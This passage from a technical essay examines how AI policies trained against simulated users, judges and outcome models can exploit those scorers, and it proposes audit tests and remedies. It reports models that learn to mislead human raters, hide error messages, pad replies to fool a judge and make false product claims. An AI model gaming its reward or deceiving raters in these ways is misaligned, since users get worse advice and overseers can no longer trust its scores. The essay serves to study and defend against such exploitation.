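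Under this rule, the KL limit would grow in step with log(pM), where M is the number of training pairs and p is the fraction of answers relevant to a given prompt. With the 10,000 training pairs in an RLHS task, the limit would be roughly 9.2 nats if every answer were relevant to every prompt, but 4.6 if only one in a hundred were. Nobody knows p for a real data set, so a developer can't calculate a stopping point this way. Aouad and colleagues tested only best-of-n and a reweighting of stored answers, and they list policy training and human preferences as future work.

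For simulators, the proxy used in their proof matters more than the scaling rule. It gives each answer its expected true reward given the data. Under the model's assumptions, any policy's average proxy score then equals its average true reward, however hard the policy optimizes. Limited knowledge therefore limits the gain in true reward but doesn't cause a decline. True reward declines only if the proxy is systematically wrong, for example too confident about unfamiliar answers.

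Similarly, an outcome model does not need information on whether option C's unlisted resolution is 8K. If 30 percent of such televisions have 8K and the model predicts 30 percent, recommending C gains no extra reward from the missing information. The problem in the earlier example was that the model predicted 70 percent.

A general-purpose language model used as the simulator has no obvious counterpart to the number of comparisons M, because nobody fitted it to a countable set of comparisons about advice. A developer using PPO could have the simulator label more pairs, but this would only make the reward model match the simulator more closely, including its mistakes.

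Other recent work suggests that the decline is less common than the early improvement. As described earlier, Gui and colleagues rarely found a decline in their real sets of answers. Developers should therefore check for the rise and fall rather than assume it will happen.

### Exploits of a language-model judge

A language-model judge resembles the evaluator in a consequence simulator more closely than a reward model does, because it reads text and follows written instructions. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to predict the next line of everyday conversations written by people. The same kind of model judged each predicted line against the real one, awarding up to one point for matching its meaning and up to one for including all its information.

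Two people then compared 100 lines from each model with the real lines, without knowing which was which. The table also includes models trained directly to make the real replies more probable.

| Training | Judge's reward, out of 2 | Average log-probability of real replies | Won against the real reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge's reward | about 1.4 | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's reward, reasoning first | about 1.8 | −10.2 | 0% |
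| Real replies | – | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Real replies, reasoning first | – | −1.24 | 49.75% |

The judge-trained models won none of the comparisons. This is stronger evidence of exploitation than the fall in log-probability, because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a policy on a few answers, which makes all others less probable even without exploitation.

Their replies were extremely long, repeated recent lines word for word, needlessly reaffirmed details of the conversation and asked superfluous questions. Some used parentheses to fit several alternative replies into one. All of these give the judge more text that might match the real line. An adviser could exploit a consequence simulator in a similar way by offering several incompatible recommendations, if the simulated user then picked whichever one the outcome model overrates.

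Gandhi and colleagues blocked some of the simpler exploits with filters and added a reward based on length, but new exploits appeared. Williams and colleagues saw the same thing when they filtered conversations with simulated users. It would probably happen with simulators too, because a filter removes one way of scoring well but leaves the incentive in place.

The judge's prompt included the real reply, much as an evaluator with hindsight is given the outcome, but this did not ensure that the judge used the reply well. An evaluator that sees both a bad purchase and a charming conversation could likewise fail to use the information about the purchase well.

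All the exploits worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model that the team hadn't used for training because of its cost. Claude's strength may explain the difference, but the policy had learned its exploits by training against Qwen, so they might have worked less well on any other judge. Separating these explanations would require training against Claude, so the result doesn't show that a stronger judge would have prevented the problem.

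The choice of judge also rested on weak evidence. The correlations with human ratings that Gandhi and colleagues report are for Claude, and they are just over 0.5 on the two criteria used. They chose Qwen because it was cheaper and its scores correlated with Claude's at more than 0.5. But two correlations of 0.5 are compatible with any correlation from −0.5 to 1 between Qwen's scores and people's.

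The policy in this study was itself a simulator of people, so the result is also relevant to building one. Training a simulated user on a judge's reward may make it implausibly wordy and agreeable, and a policy trained on that user would then learn from its reactions. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), makes the related point that rewards based on feedback from AI judges pass on the judges' blind spots. In a consequence simulator, blind spots can enter through the simulated user, the outcome model and the evaluator.

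### Human raters who check the answer

People can also approve of wrong answers, even when paid to find the right ones. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter models with PPO and asked people to check the models' answers from before and after training.

In the first task, from the QuALITY data set, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. In the second task, from APPS, the model wrote a program, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct and could run it on their own tests. Raters earned more when they were right.

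For the reading task, the team tried two reward models. One was trained on human judgments of similar arguments, and the other on general preferences collected by Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots.

| Task and reward | Rater errors, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
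| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points respectively, while correctness hardly changed. In the first row, raters did worse than chance after training.

The trained models invented more convincing evidence, picked misleading quotations and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and had fewer of the obvious errors that raters looked for. One of these programs passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent, but its failures were easier for raters to notice.

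The programming reward was a crude simulation of a human rater. In a pilot study, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available. The correlation between this reward and a real rater's verdict was 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation between two raters' verdicts (0.63). Simulated reward and human approval then rose together, but correctness did not improve. A more accurate simulation of the raters would not have helped, because the raters missed the errors.

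The team also trained models directly on correctness. Their correctness improved, and raters' acceptance of wrong answers rose far less than it had after the original training. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, rather than PPO itself.

The study's main claim is now in serious doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected these bugs for one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and Carroll also co-wrote the study by Williams and colleagues.

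The criticism concerns how Wen and colleagues trained the models. Real people still made errors when judging those models' answers, but the error rates are no longer good evidence of what ordinary RLHF does. At most, they illustrate how badly a model trained on a defective reward can mislead raters, and a developer should not use them to estimate the risk from a consequence simulator. The human study in RLHS gives separate evidence that people can miss false claims, although its shoppers had no specification table to check the claims against.

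### Raters who see only part of what happened

Wen's raters had everything they needed except time. In other cases, the rater never sees the relevant facts. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyze this problem mathematically. Let G(s) be the true value of a sequence of events s, and let o be what the rater observes of it. The rater forms a belief B(s′|o) about which sequence s′ actually occurred. Ordinary RLHF then rewards

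G_obs(s) = Σ_s′ B(s′|o) G(s′)

which is how good the events look to the rater. Their example is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages from the log. Suppose a failure with a visible error is worth −5, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −10, because nobody will fix it. If the log is empty, the rater assigns probability p to a hidden failure and otherwise assumes that the assistant never tried, which is worth 0. The hidden failure therefore looks as if it were worth −10p. If p is below one half, training favours hiding the error, even though this is twice as bad.

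Lang and colleagues define two ways in which a policy can go wrong compared with a reference policy. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it looks better to the rater than the reference policy does and the rater overestimates it by more on average. It shows overjustification if the rater underestimates it by less on average but its true value is lower, as might happen when an assistant fills the log with unwanted detail to prove that it did the work. Lang and colleagues prove that if events fully determine observations, a policy that maximizes the rater's impression but not true value must show at least one of these failures compared with a truly optimal policy that does not also maximize that impression.

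Partial hindsight in RLHS creates the same kind of problem, since the evaluator never learned of the cheaper dishwasher.

Overjustification suggests that a policy can exploit a simulator that underrates answers by choosing those it underrates least. Suppose a simulation covers the first month after someone asks for an exercise plan. Over a year, a slow plan has a utility of 1 and a quick plan has a utility of 0.5, but only 0.2 of the slow plan's utility appears in the first month, compared with 0.4 of the quick plan's. Training therefore favours the quick plan, which raises simulated reward by 0.2 but lowers true utility by 0.5. Because the simulator underrates both plans, an auditor who searched only for overrated answers would miss the problem.

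The theory doesn't cover everything a consequence simulator can get wrong. Lang and colleagues assume that events really happen and that the rater sees part of them. A simulator may invent events, which are still false even if the evaluator sees every detail. They also assume that observations depend only on the state of the world, and they leave out the case of an AI that tells people how its own actions turned out. A simulator comes close to that case when its outcome model reads the policy's answer, because the claims in the answer can determine the outcome the evaluator sees.

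Lang and colleagues show that even a developer who knows the rater's beliefs exactly may be unable to work out what the rater values, because different values can produce the same feedback. In four small tests, accounting for the rater's beliefs led to the best policy three times, and they attribute one of those results to luck. The developer of a simulator can often avoid this difficulty by giving the evaluator the complete record of the simulated events.

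### Four kinds of scorer compared

| | Reward model | Language-model judge | Human rater | Consequence simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is scored | The answer | The answer, sometimes against a reference | The answer, or the visible part of its results | The predicted results of the answer |
| Can an auditor inspect the prediction? | No, there is only a score | Partly, if the judge gives reasons | Partly, by asking the rater | Yes, each rollout describes an action and an outcome |
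| Randomness | None in the score | Some, if the judge samples its text | Ratings differ between people and occasions | The action, the outcome and the rating can all vary |
| Cost of another attempt | Very low | Low | Minutes of paid time | Several model responses |
| Susceptibility to persuasion | No beliefs, but it may reward features that swayed the people who labelled its data | Wording can sway it even with a reference in view | Open to persuasion, but may grow suspicious | The simulated user is open to it by design, the other parts if they read the answer |
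| Do later outcomes correct the error? | Only after new labels and retraining | Only if someone supplies the outcome | Yes, if the person sees the outcome and rates again | Only if the predicted outcome is right |

A simulator's greatest advantage over a reward model is that its output contains specific claims an auditor can check. A reward model might give an answer about train tickets a score of 0.83, and nobody could tell which assumption about the railway led to that score. A simulator's rollout would include the claim that the refund arrived, which an auditor could compare with the fare rules. But a rollout can still omit something important even when everything in it is correct.

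When a simulator's outcomes are random, a false claim can score highly even if it usually fails. Suppose a false claim succeeds in 30 percent of the outcome model's rollouts. If the policy writes 16 answers containing the claim and each gets one rollout, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.7 percent. A developer who keeps only the highest-scoring answer will almost certainly keep a false one that succeeded by chance. Averaging many rollouts per answer would show that the claim usually fails.

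A human rater takes far longer than a reward model to score each attempt. Aouad and colleagues scored 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts. At three minutes per answer, as in the reading task, a person would need about 410 hours for a single prompt. A simulator falls somewhere in between, since one rollout may take several long model responses. However, once a developer has trained a reward model to imitate the simulator, scoring the policy's further attempts takes much less compute.

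Unlike simulators, human raters can also correct their judgments by seeing the real outcome, as the shoppers in the RLHS study did once they learned what they had bought. A simulated shopper can do this only if the simulation represents the television accurately. If the simulated outcome instead matches the chatbot's false claim, the shopper's later rating confirms the error.

### Is a simulator both endlessly available and easy to persuade?

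These comparisons suggest, pessimistically, that a consequence simulator is as available as a reward model and as open to persuasion as a person. The claim about availability is roughly right. A simulated attempt takes more compute than a call to a reward model, but a policy can still make thousands of them. A frozen simulator also starts every rollout with no memory of earlier ones, so a false claim that succeeded once can keep succeeding indefinitely, whereas people might start to notice it after a few disappointing purchases.

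The second half is true of the simulated user, which must be persuadable to resemble a person, but not of an outcome model kept separate from the answer.

RLHS allows a partial test of how much this matters. Immediate and hindsight feedback used the same simulated users and the same number of training pairs, so the scorer was equally available in both. Adding partial hindsight still greatly improved true utility. This suggests that most of the harm came from using ratings that persuasive answers could inflate, not from the scorer's availability alone. But the test is weak evidence about heavy use of a simulator, because the policy never tried new answers on it during training, and the outcomes may have come from the specification table.

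A simulator may be persuaded by things that would not persuade people. Replies that scored about 1.8 out of 2 with Gandhi's judge never beat a real reply when people chose between them. Wen's models, by contrast, misled the people who checked their answers. Tricks that fool only the simulator are easier to catch by asking people, but they still waste training and may leave users with worse advice.

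The summary also leaves out steering, which can exploit an outcome model's error without any persuasive text. The nearest equivalent in a reward model is an error on unfamiliar answers. Strange wording is often a sign that a reward model has been exploited, but an auditor who looked for it could easily miss a plain sentence recommending option C.

Gao and colleagues found that a policy with 6 billion parameters overoptimized reward models no more than one with 1.2 billion, but this reassuring result is especially risky to apply to simulators. They tested only these two sizes and cautioned that their models were too weak to actively manipulate a proxy. In the dialogue study, letting the policy reason before it replied raised the judge's reward from about 1.4 to 1.8 and made the real replies far less probable. A simulator that withstood optimization by one policy may therefore be exploited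 by a more capable one.

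## Testing whether a policy is exploiting its simulator

A developer always knows a policy's simulated reward but rarely its true utility, so a test for simulator exploitation must compare the reward with something else. The easiest test to run uses only the simulator. Harder ones need a second simulator, cases with known real outcomes, or people who act on the advice. Training keeps changing the policy, so passing a test at one point doesn't guarantee passing it later.

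### Remove the reassurance and rerun the outcome model

An outcome model is open to direct influence if it predicts a better result for the same purchase when the chatbot adds "You'll love it". An auditor can check this without knowing how the purchase actually turned out.

The auditor takes an answer y and makes a second version, y′, with the same facts and the same recommendation but no reassurance. The simulated user doesn't choose again. Instead, the auditor enters the same action a, such as "buys option A", in both runs. The outcome model then predicts what follows several times for each version, and the auditor compares the averages:

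D = Σ_o [P(o|a, y) − P(o|a, y′)] u(o)

Here u(o) is the utility of outcome o, computed by a fixed formula so that the evaluator's reaction to the wording doesn't affect the result. To test the evaluator, the auditor would show it both conversations paired with the same outcome.

Suppose an auditor does this for 400 pairs, each from a different user question. The mean difference is 0.12 on a scale from −1 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The standard error is 0.6/√400 = 0.03, and the 95 percent interval is 0.12 ± 1.96 × 0.03, or about 0.06 to 0.18. The interval excludes zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

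This calculation treats the pairs as independent. If the 400 pairs were ten versions each of 40 questions, and differences for the same question had a correlation of 0.3, the standard error would be about 0.058 and the interval about 0.01 to 0.23. Running more rollouts for each pair reduces the noise in each difference but does not remove the need for more questions.

The mean also doesn't show how the effect is spread across pairs. A difference of 0.12 could come from a small shift in every pair, or from 6 percent of pairs in which the predicted outcome flips from the worst to the best. Flips are more dangerous because a policy that keeps generating new answers can learn the wording that causes them. The auditor should read the pairs with the largest differences, even if the mean is close to zero.

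This shows only that the outcome model has a weakness. Training exploited it if the policy now offers reassurance more often than it did before. If 20 percent of answers contained reassurance before training and 70 percent do afterwards, and reassurance adds 0.12 to an answer's simulated reward, the increase accounts for 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.06 of the gain in average simulated reward. If the total gain was 0.30, the remaining 0.24 comes from real improvement, errors that this test did not target, or both.

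An outcome model that never receives the answer should give a difference of zero, apart from random variation between rollouts, so the test is also a good way to find leaks, such as a summary that repeats the chatbot's claims. But it cannot detect steering, because the auditor has fixed the action. The plain recommendation of option C, whose resolution nobody knows, would pass. To look for steering, the auditor has to let the simulated user choose, list the actions that became more common during training, and check the outcomes predicted for those actions against other evidence.

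The test also works only for outcomes that wording cannot actually change. Reassurance won't alter a refund rule, but it may well make someone less anxious, so an outcome model that predicts less anxiety could be right.

### Why one rewrite is not enough

A language model is the practical way to produce 400 rewrites, but it tends to change more than it should. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem while measuring how much a reward model responds to one attribute of an answer, such as its sentiment. Comparing positive answers with negative ones gives misleading results if, for example, the negative ones also contain more typos. Asking a language model to change only the sentiment doesn't solve this, because GPT-4o nearly always corrects the typos too.

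Their remedy is to rewrite twice. With Re(y, 0) for a rewrite of y without the attribute and Re(y, 1) for a rewrite with it, the estimate for an answer that has the attribute is

R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

where R is the reward. Both texts have now been through the rewriter, so neither has typos, and their effect cancels.

For example, suppose the outcome model gives the original answers an average of 0.40, the versions without reassurance 0.34, and the versions with reassurance put back 0.46. Comparing the originals with the first rewrites gives an effect of 0.06, while comparing the two sets of rewrites gives 0.12. The rewriter's tidying had raised both of its versions by 0.06, so the first comparison underestimated the effect by half.

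Reber and colleagues prove that the double rewrite gives the right answer on average under two conditions. The rewriter's unwanted changes must not depend on whether it is adding or removing the attribute, and their effect on the reward must not depend on whether the attribute is present. Reassurance may well violate the first condition. Removing it shortens an answer and adding it lengthens one, so if an outcome model scores longer answers higher, the test would wrongly attribute that effect to reassurance. An auditor can control for this by replacing the reassuring sentence with a neutral one of the same length.

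Someone also has to check that the facts stayed the same. "Moles like yours are almost always harmless" is comforting, but it also states a probability. Deleting it removes information that a good outcome model might use, and the difference would then reflect more than tone.

Reber and colleagues also distinguish an attribute's effect on answers that already have it from its effect on answers that lack it, and the two may differ. For reassurance, an auditor can use the first effect to measure how much the current score of reassuring answers depends on the reassurance. The effect on answers without reassurance shows how much the policy could still gain by adding some, so it is the better guide to what further training will encourage.

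### Score successive checkpoints on another simulator

Rewriting reveals only the errors that an auditor thinks to look for. A held-out simulator, which is used only for testing, can reveal others. The developer saves copies of the policy during training, called checkpoints, and runs each one with both the training simulator and the held-out one.

The difference between the two gains has a simple interpretation. Let S be the reward from the training simulator, S′ the reward from the held-out one, and E and E′ the amounts by which they overrate the policy. Because S = U + E and S′ = U + E′, true utility cancels, and over any stretch of training

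ΔS − ΔS′ = ΔE − ΔE′

Suppose the policy gains 0.5 in the training simulator, 0.3 in the held-out one and 0.1 in reality. Exploitation then accounts for 0.4 of the training gain, but comparing the two simulators detects only 0.2. If both simulators accepted the same false claims equally often, the comparison would detect no exploitation.

The comparison has to use changes in score rather than absolute scores, because every assistant scores higher with a cooperative simulated user than with a difficult one.

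*LOGIGEN* gives a clear example of a decline that only a held-out simulator revealed. The agent handles customer-service requests by talking to a simulated user and changing records in a database. A program computes the reward by comparing the database with the correct final state. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model twice with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the simulated user. The user's temperature was 0.1 in one run, so its replies to the same message hardly varied, and 1.0 in the other.

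During training, the agent trained at temperature 0.1 earned higher rewards, and earned them sooner, than the agent trained at temperature 1.0. Its scores on τ²-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks, stayed high across checkpoints when DeepSeek-V3.2 played the user. But when GPT-4.1 played the user, the agent's score on the retail tasks peaked at around 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The temperature 1.0 agent's scores with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved, and it eventually overtook the other agent.

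The researchers attribute the fall to phrasing that draws extra hints or favourable replies from DeepSeek-V3.2. The agent may instead have had too little practice with varied replies and lost its ability to handle them. Both explanations fit the curves, but counting how often the simulated user volunteers information at each checkpoint would help distinguish between them.

The database check correctly determined what happened in each conversation, so the weak part of this simulation was the simulated user. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about errors in predicted outcomes. GPT-4.1 is also not a real customer, and part of the fall in performance could come from the particular way it responds. But the same agent had done better with GPT-4.1 a few hundred steps earlier, so the extra training removed an ability it once had.

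The study's main result shows why an auditor should check which model simulated the user. The best *LOGIGEN* agent completed 79.5 percent of τ²-Bench tasks, close to GPT-5's 80.0 percent. But the *LOGIGEN* agent was tested with the same user simulator it had trained with, DeepSeek-V3.2, while GPT-5 was tested with GPT-4.1. The good results at temperature 1.0 make serious exploitation less likely, but the 79.5 percent score was not measured on a held-out simulator.

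### How different a held-out simulator has to be

Suh and colleagues tested each of their assistants with simulated users that were not used to train it, and they propose this as a practical substitute for testing with people. One of these simulated users was fine-tuned on messages that real people wrote to different chatbots in a later period. The table shows scores out of 100 from language-model judges.

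| Simulated user in the test | Original assistant | Trained with the role-playing user | Trained with the fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned user, held out from all training | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The two trained assistants look equally good with the role-playing user. With the held-out user, their scores differ by almost ten points, and the higher-scoring assistant is the one people preferred in the human study, so the test ranked the two correctly.

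The held-out user was much less reliable for judging whether training with the role-playing user had helped at all. It showed a gain of 11.9 points, but people showed no detectable preference for the trained assistant over the original. One likely reason is that the models that scored these conversations were apparently the same ones that had supplied the training reward, so anything the assistant had learned that raised their scores would still do so with a different user. The tasks also differed, since people did only writing tasks.

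A developer who wants an independent check should therefore replace the evaluator and the outcome model as well as the simulated user, ideally with models from another family. Even then, language models trained on similar text may reproduce the same outdated fare rule. A database or a calculation is a better check on important facts than another language model.

Prompting a simulated user to be difficult does not reliably make it realistic. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compared an ordinary prompt with one that told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and push back. On the same 50 tasks, the new prompt made the simulated customer's politeness more realistic and reduced how much it revealed at the start. But the customer expressed too much uncertainty and showed no more emotion than before. An alternative is to use trained simulators,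 such as the users in *MIMESIS* (2026) that withhold information or start from false premises.

Test conversations also need to be long enough. Suh and colleagues compared two assistants, one trained with the fine-tuned user and the other with a simulated user that started from a real person's first message and role-played the rest. In tests with the fine-tuned user, the gap between the assistants grew with each turn, so stopping after one or two replies would have missed most of it. In tests with the role-playing user, the gap stayed roughly constant.

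### Ask the policy which answer will score higher

If a policy has learned what its simulator overrates, it might be able to predict the simulator's scores. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* reports a test of this kind, in which the policy could not reliably tell which of two plans had scored higher.

The policy, Qwen3-30B-A3B, received the regulation, the scoring criteria and a growing list of loopholes already closed. It did not receive the list of actions that the simulator, Gemini-3-flash, could recognize, or the fixed rules for their effects. Using fixed rules makes the scores more consistent but does not ensure that they are correct.

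Each of the 441 pairs contained one successful and one unsuccessful plan from a similar stage of training. The researchers had the policy model choose between the plans in each pair, presented in both orders, and 53.7 percent of its 882 answers were correct.

Most of this small advantage over guessing may not matter, because the model had a strong tendency to pick whichever plan came first. It picked the first plan 66.0 percent of the time when that plan was the successful one and 58.5 percent of the time when it was not. The 7.5-point difference suggests at most a weak ability to predict the simulator.

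The researchers go too far in concluding from this that the policy was not simply exploiting the simulator. Near-chance accuracy is evidence against deliberate exploitation that the policy could describe, but only weak evidence against exploitation learned by trial and error. Ha and Schmidhuber's controller exploited its simulator by making fireballs disappear, though it could not answer questions.

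High accuracy would not prove exploitation either, because a policy that is good at tenancy law could predict an accurate simulator's scores very well. The test is more informative on pairs of answers where the simulator gives the higher score to the one known to have had the worse result. The auditor can ask the policy which answer the simulator will score higher and, in a separate conversation, which would help the person more. If the policy picks the higher-scoring answer the first time and the other answer the second time, it can distinguish a high score from good advice. Asking the starting model the same questions would show whether the policy learned this in training.

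Asking the questions takes almost no work, but these pairs require known results, so the test takes more work than it seems to. A clear positive result is useful, but a negative one doesn't settle whether the policy is exploiting its simulator.

### What the human check of the simulator covered

In the same study, people checked part of the simulator, which is a more direct approach. Eight annotators reviewed 64 plans, two working independently on each. They compared each plan with the actions the simulator had recorded and decided whether those actions were a reasonable reading of the plan. They accepted about 90 percent of the readings.

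The annotators accepted the simulator's readings less often when it had recorded an action, which is where errors matter most. They accepted every reading for the 18 plans with no recorded action. For the other 46 plans, they accepted 85.9 percent, and both annotators agreed with the simulator on only 73.9 percent of those plans. An auditor looking for exploitation should sample mainly from high-scoring plans late in training, since training selected those plans.

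The check also didn't cover the prediction itself, because annotators didn't see the simulated results or the score. In the published prompt, the simulator identifies the actions and predicts their results in one step, with the full plan as input. The wording of a plan could therefore change the predicted results even if the recorded actions stayed the same.

One published plan for saving money on flights ends by claiming that "the traveler achieves a high-reward score". The study does not show that such claims raised the score. An easy way to find out whether they did would be to delete them from a few hundred plans and rerun the simulator with the same actions.

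### Compare simulated training with real training

For tasks that software can carry out, a developer can measure real results directly. Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) measured them for Simia, their system for training agents in simulated environments, in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*. They fine-tuned the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on simulated examples of office work, then gave it 64 steps of reinforcement learning on tasks that involve a single application, such as a calendar. The agent worked with the real software in one version, while in the other the language model o4-mini wrote the software's responses and decided whether the agent had succeeded.

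The table shows the share of harder tasks from OfficeBench that the agent then completed.

| Training | Two applications | Three applications |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| Reinforcement learning with the real software | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| Reinforcement learning with the simulated software | 64.7% | 34.5% |

Simulated training did not hurt, even though one model supplied both the consequences and the reward. Li and colleagues suggest that the simulator's feedback taught the agent more than the real software's would have, despite being less faithful. When an agent tried to schedule something at a bad time, the real software returned a short, fixed error message, while o4-mini explained that the event overlapped with a lunch break.

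However, the advantage over real training is small. The study's percentages are consistent with test sets of about 51 and 55 tasks, so the differences would be roughly two and three tasks. A safer conclusion is that simulated training did about as well as real training.

The experiment is also weak evidence about longer training. The *LOGIGEN* agent got worse only after 600 steps or more, almost ten times as many as here, although a step does not mean the same thing in both studies. The published comparison covers only final scores, so it cannot show whether simulated and real results had begun to diverge. To find out, a developer would need to plot o4-mini's verdicts and the real software's results for the same checkpoints. If the share of tasks that o4-mini accepts keeps rising while the share the agent really completes levels off or falls, the agent is probably exploiting the simulator.

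Li and colleagues made no such comparison on τ²-Bench, because even in its "real" environment, where a program runs the database, the user is simulated.

A database check and a customer can also disagree about whether a task succeeded. Real people played the customer in 495 conversations for *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They judged the task successful in 70.6 percent of the cases that failed the database check, and the association between the two verdicts was only 0.168 on a scale from 0 to 1. The check may have been too strict and counted harmless differences in the records as failures, or people may not have noticed that the agent had changed the wrong thing, just as customers wouldn't notice a booking that silently failed. An auditor needs to look at the failed cases to decide which measure to trust.

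### Compare simulated reward with people's choices

Tests with people are expensive partly because simulated tasks don't transfer easily to human participants. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) gives the example of a customer who asks to exchange a pair of shoes, then decides to ask for a refund instead. A participant following this script would be acting a part, much like the simulated user they are supposed to replace. The researchers instead let participants write freely while a language model tracked the conversation and offered cards with suggestions for where to take it next.

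Suh and colleagues avoided scripts by letting people choose a topic they knew something about, such as a blog post on learning a language as an adult. Participants wrote to two anonymous assistants at once for at least five turns. At each turn they picked the better reply, explained why, and continued from there. At least 90 people compared each pair of assistants, which produced at least 450 choices per pair.

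The explanations are useful for an audit because they help show what training taught the assistant. Participants liked the thorough, polished drafts of the assistant trained with the role-playing user, but often found its writing stiff and heavy on bullet points. A simulated user or a judge might reward these habits more than people do. A developer could test this with paired rewrites that turn the bullet points into ordinary paragraphs.

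Replaying real conversations is cheaper than recruiting people. In WildBench, an assistant receives the beginning of a real conversation and writes the next reply, so the test needs no simulated user. Three language models not used in training judged the replies and preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing user to the original 55.4 percent of the time, with a margin of error of 2.7 points. Given the margins of error and the different tasks, this is compatible with the nearly even split in the human study, and in both tests the gain was far smaller than the training reward suggested. But a replay covers only one reply, so it doesn't test what the assistant does after the person reacts.

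All of these comparisons measure which reply people or judges prefer, so advice that people like but that later turns out badly for them would do well in every one.

### A direct test on advice

No published study appears to have trained an adviser on simulated outcomes, tracked its simulated reward during training, and measured at each stage what happened to real people who acted on its advice. The RLHS human study comes closest because it measured real shoppers' utility, but it compared finished policies trained on fixed pairs.

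Such a test is feasible for advice with quick, checkable results, such as choosing a product or fixing a software setting. A developer could save three checkpoints, assign people to them at random, and record what each person did and the result. If individual utilities have a standard deviation of 0.8, the developer would need about 250 people per checkpoint, or 750 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 between two checkpoints.

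People's actions would also show which part of the simulator was wrong. If the simulated user buys option C far more often than participants do after reading the same answer, the simulated user is inaccurate. To test the outcome model, the developer can enter the action a participant took and compare the prediction with what happened. If the predictions are accurate for the first checkpoint but too optimistic for the last, the policy has moved towards the outcome model's errors.

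A test of this size would still miss rare harms. If an adviser seriously misleads 1 person in 100, the 250 people at a checkpoint will most likely include two or three who are affected, and there is an 8 percent chance that they will include none. For medical, legal or financial advice, the developer could not ethically let participants act on answers suspected of being harmful. The developer would instead have to ask experts to review those answers, or run the outcome model on past cases with recorded results. Past cases cover only actions that people have already taken, so they provide little evidence about any new strategy the policy has found.

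## Reducing the exploitation

Developers should first try changing the simulator's input, because this costs less than improving the simulator, adding more simulators or testing with people.

### Pass on the action and look up the outcome

The outcome model should receive only the action that the simulated user chose and facts from a source the policy cannot write to, in a fixed form instead of free text. The form might contain "buy, option A", with the action taken from a closed list, and option A's row from the specification table. The simulated shopper's written reasoning should go only into the log, because it can repeat the chatbot's claims. Code that rejects any action outside the list enforces this more reliably than an instruction telling the outcome model to ignore the conversation.

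When a rule or record determines a result, a language model doesn't need to predict it. In their survey of text world models, Li and colleagues distinguish between simulators that describe the world in free text, in structured records, and in executable code. Free text does little to keep predictions consistent or complete. Code is easier to reproduce and enforces constraints better, provided the domain has precise rules. Their overview lists executable simulators for physical, digital and abstract environments but none for social ones, which include user simulation. In a shopping adviser's simulator, a program can check whether option B has 8K, but a language model still has to predict whether the customer buys it.

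Language models can also predict structured environments well. The survey cites about 99 percent accuracy per step in text worlds such as ALFWorld. But even if errors were independent, a 20-step simulation would contain at least one error about 18 percent of the time, and training would favour the actions whose errors raise the score. A lookup can also be wrong if the table is outdated or the program has a bug, but the chatbot's wording cannot change the result.

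If the table lists option C's resolution as "not specified", it doesn't determine what a customer who buys C will get. One solution is to build the training cases from products with known specifications and hide some features from the policy. If 30 percent of products like C have 8K, the simulated customers who buy them will get 8K 30 percent of the time, and recommending C will earn its true value of −0.36 on average. However, the developer has to hide features in the same cases where real shops omit them. Sellers may omit the resolution mostly when it is poor, so hiding it at random would make unlisted resolutions look better than they are.

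This remedy works only for advice that leads to a recognizable action with a recorded result. It is also supported more by argument than by experiment, since Liang and colleagues did not compare runs with and without the conversation in the outcome model's prompt. Separation alone does not prevent steering, but correct lookups also prevent steering towards the outcomes they cover, because the simulator no longer overrates those outcomes.

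### Why the simulated user must still read the answer

It may seem safer to hide the answer from every part of the simulator. But if the simulated user doesn't read it, the probability of action a is the same after every answer, p(a|y) = p(a). With a separate outcome model and an evaluator who sees only the outcome, the simulated reward is then

S(y) = Σ_a p(a) Σ_o P(o|a) g(o)

The answer y no longer appears on the right-hand side, so every answer earns the same reward and the policy has nothing to learn.

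The simulated user also shouldn't know facts that a real person wouldn't know. Suppose a simulated shopper can see the specification table and therefore buys option B half the time, whatever the chatbot says. The false claim that A has 8K would earn −0.9 with real shoppers, but here it earns 0.5, the same as the honest answer, so training would no longer favor the lie but wouldn't discourage it either.

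The simulated user in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* receives the correct solution so that it can pursue a consistent goal. According to the paper, simulated users that are only prompted to play their role tend to reveal this solution too early. For an adviser, it is safer to give the simulated user a goal and a budget but no answers.

### Vary the simulator

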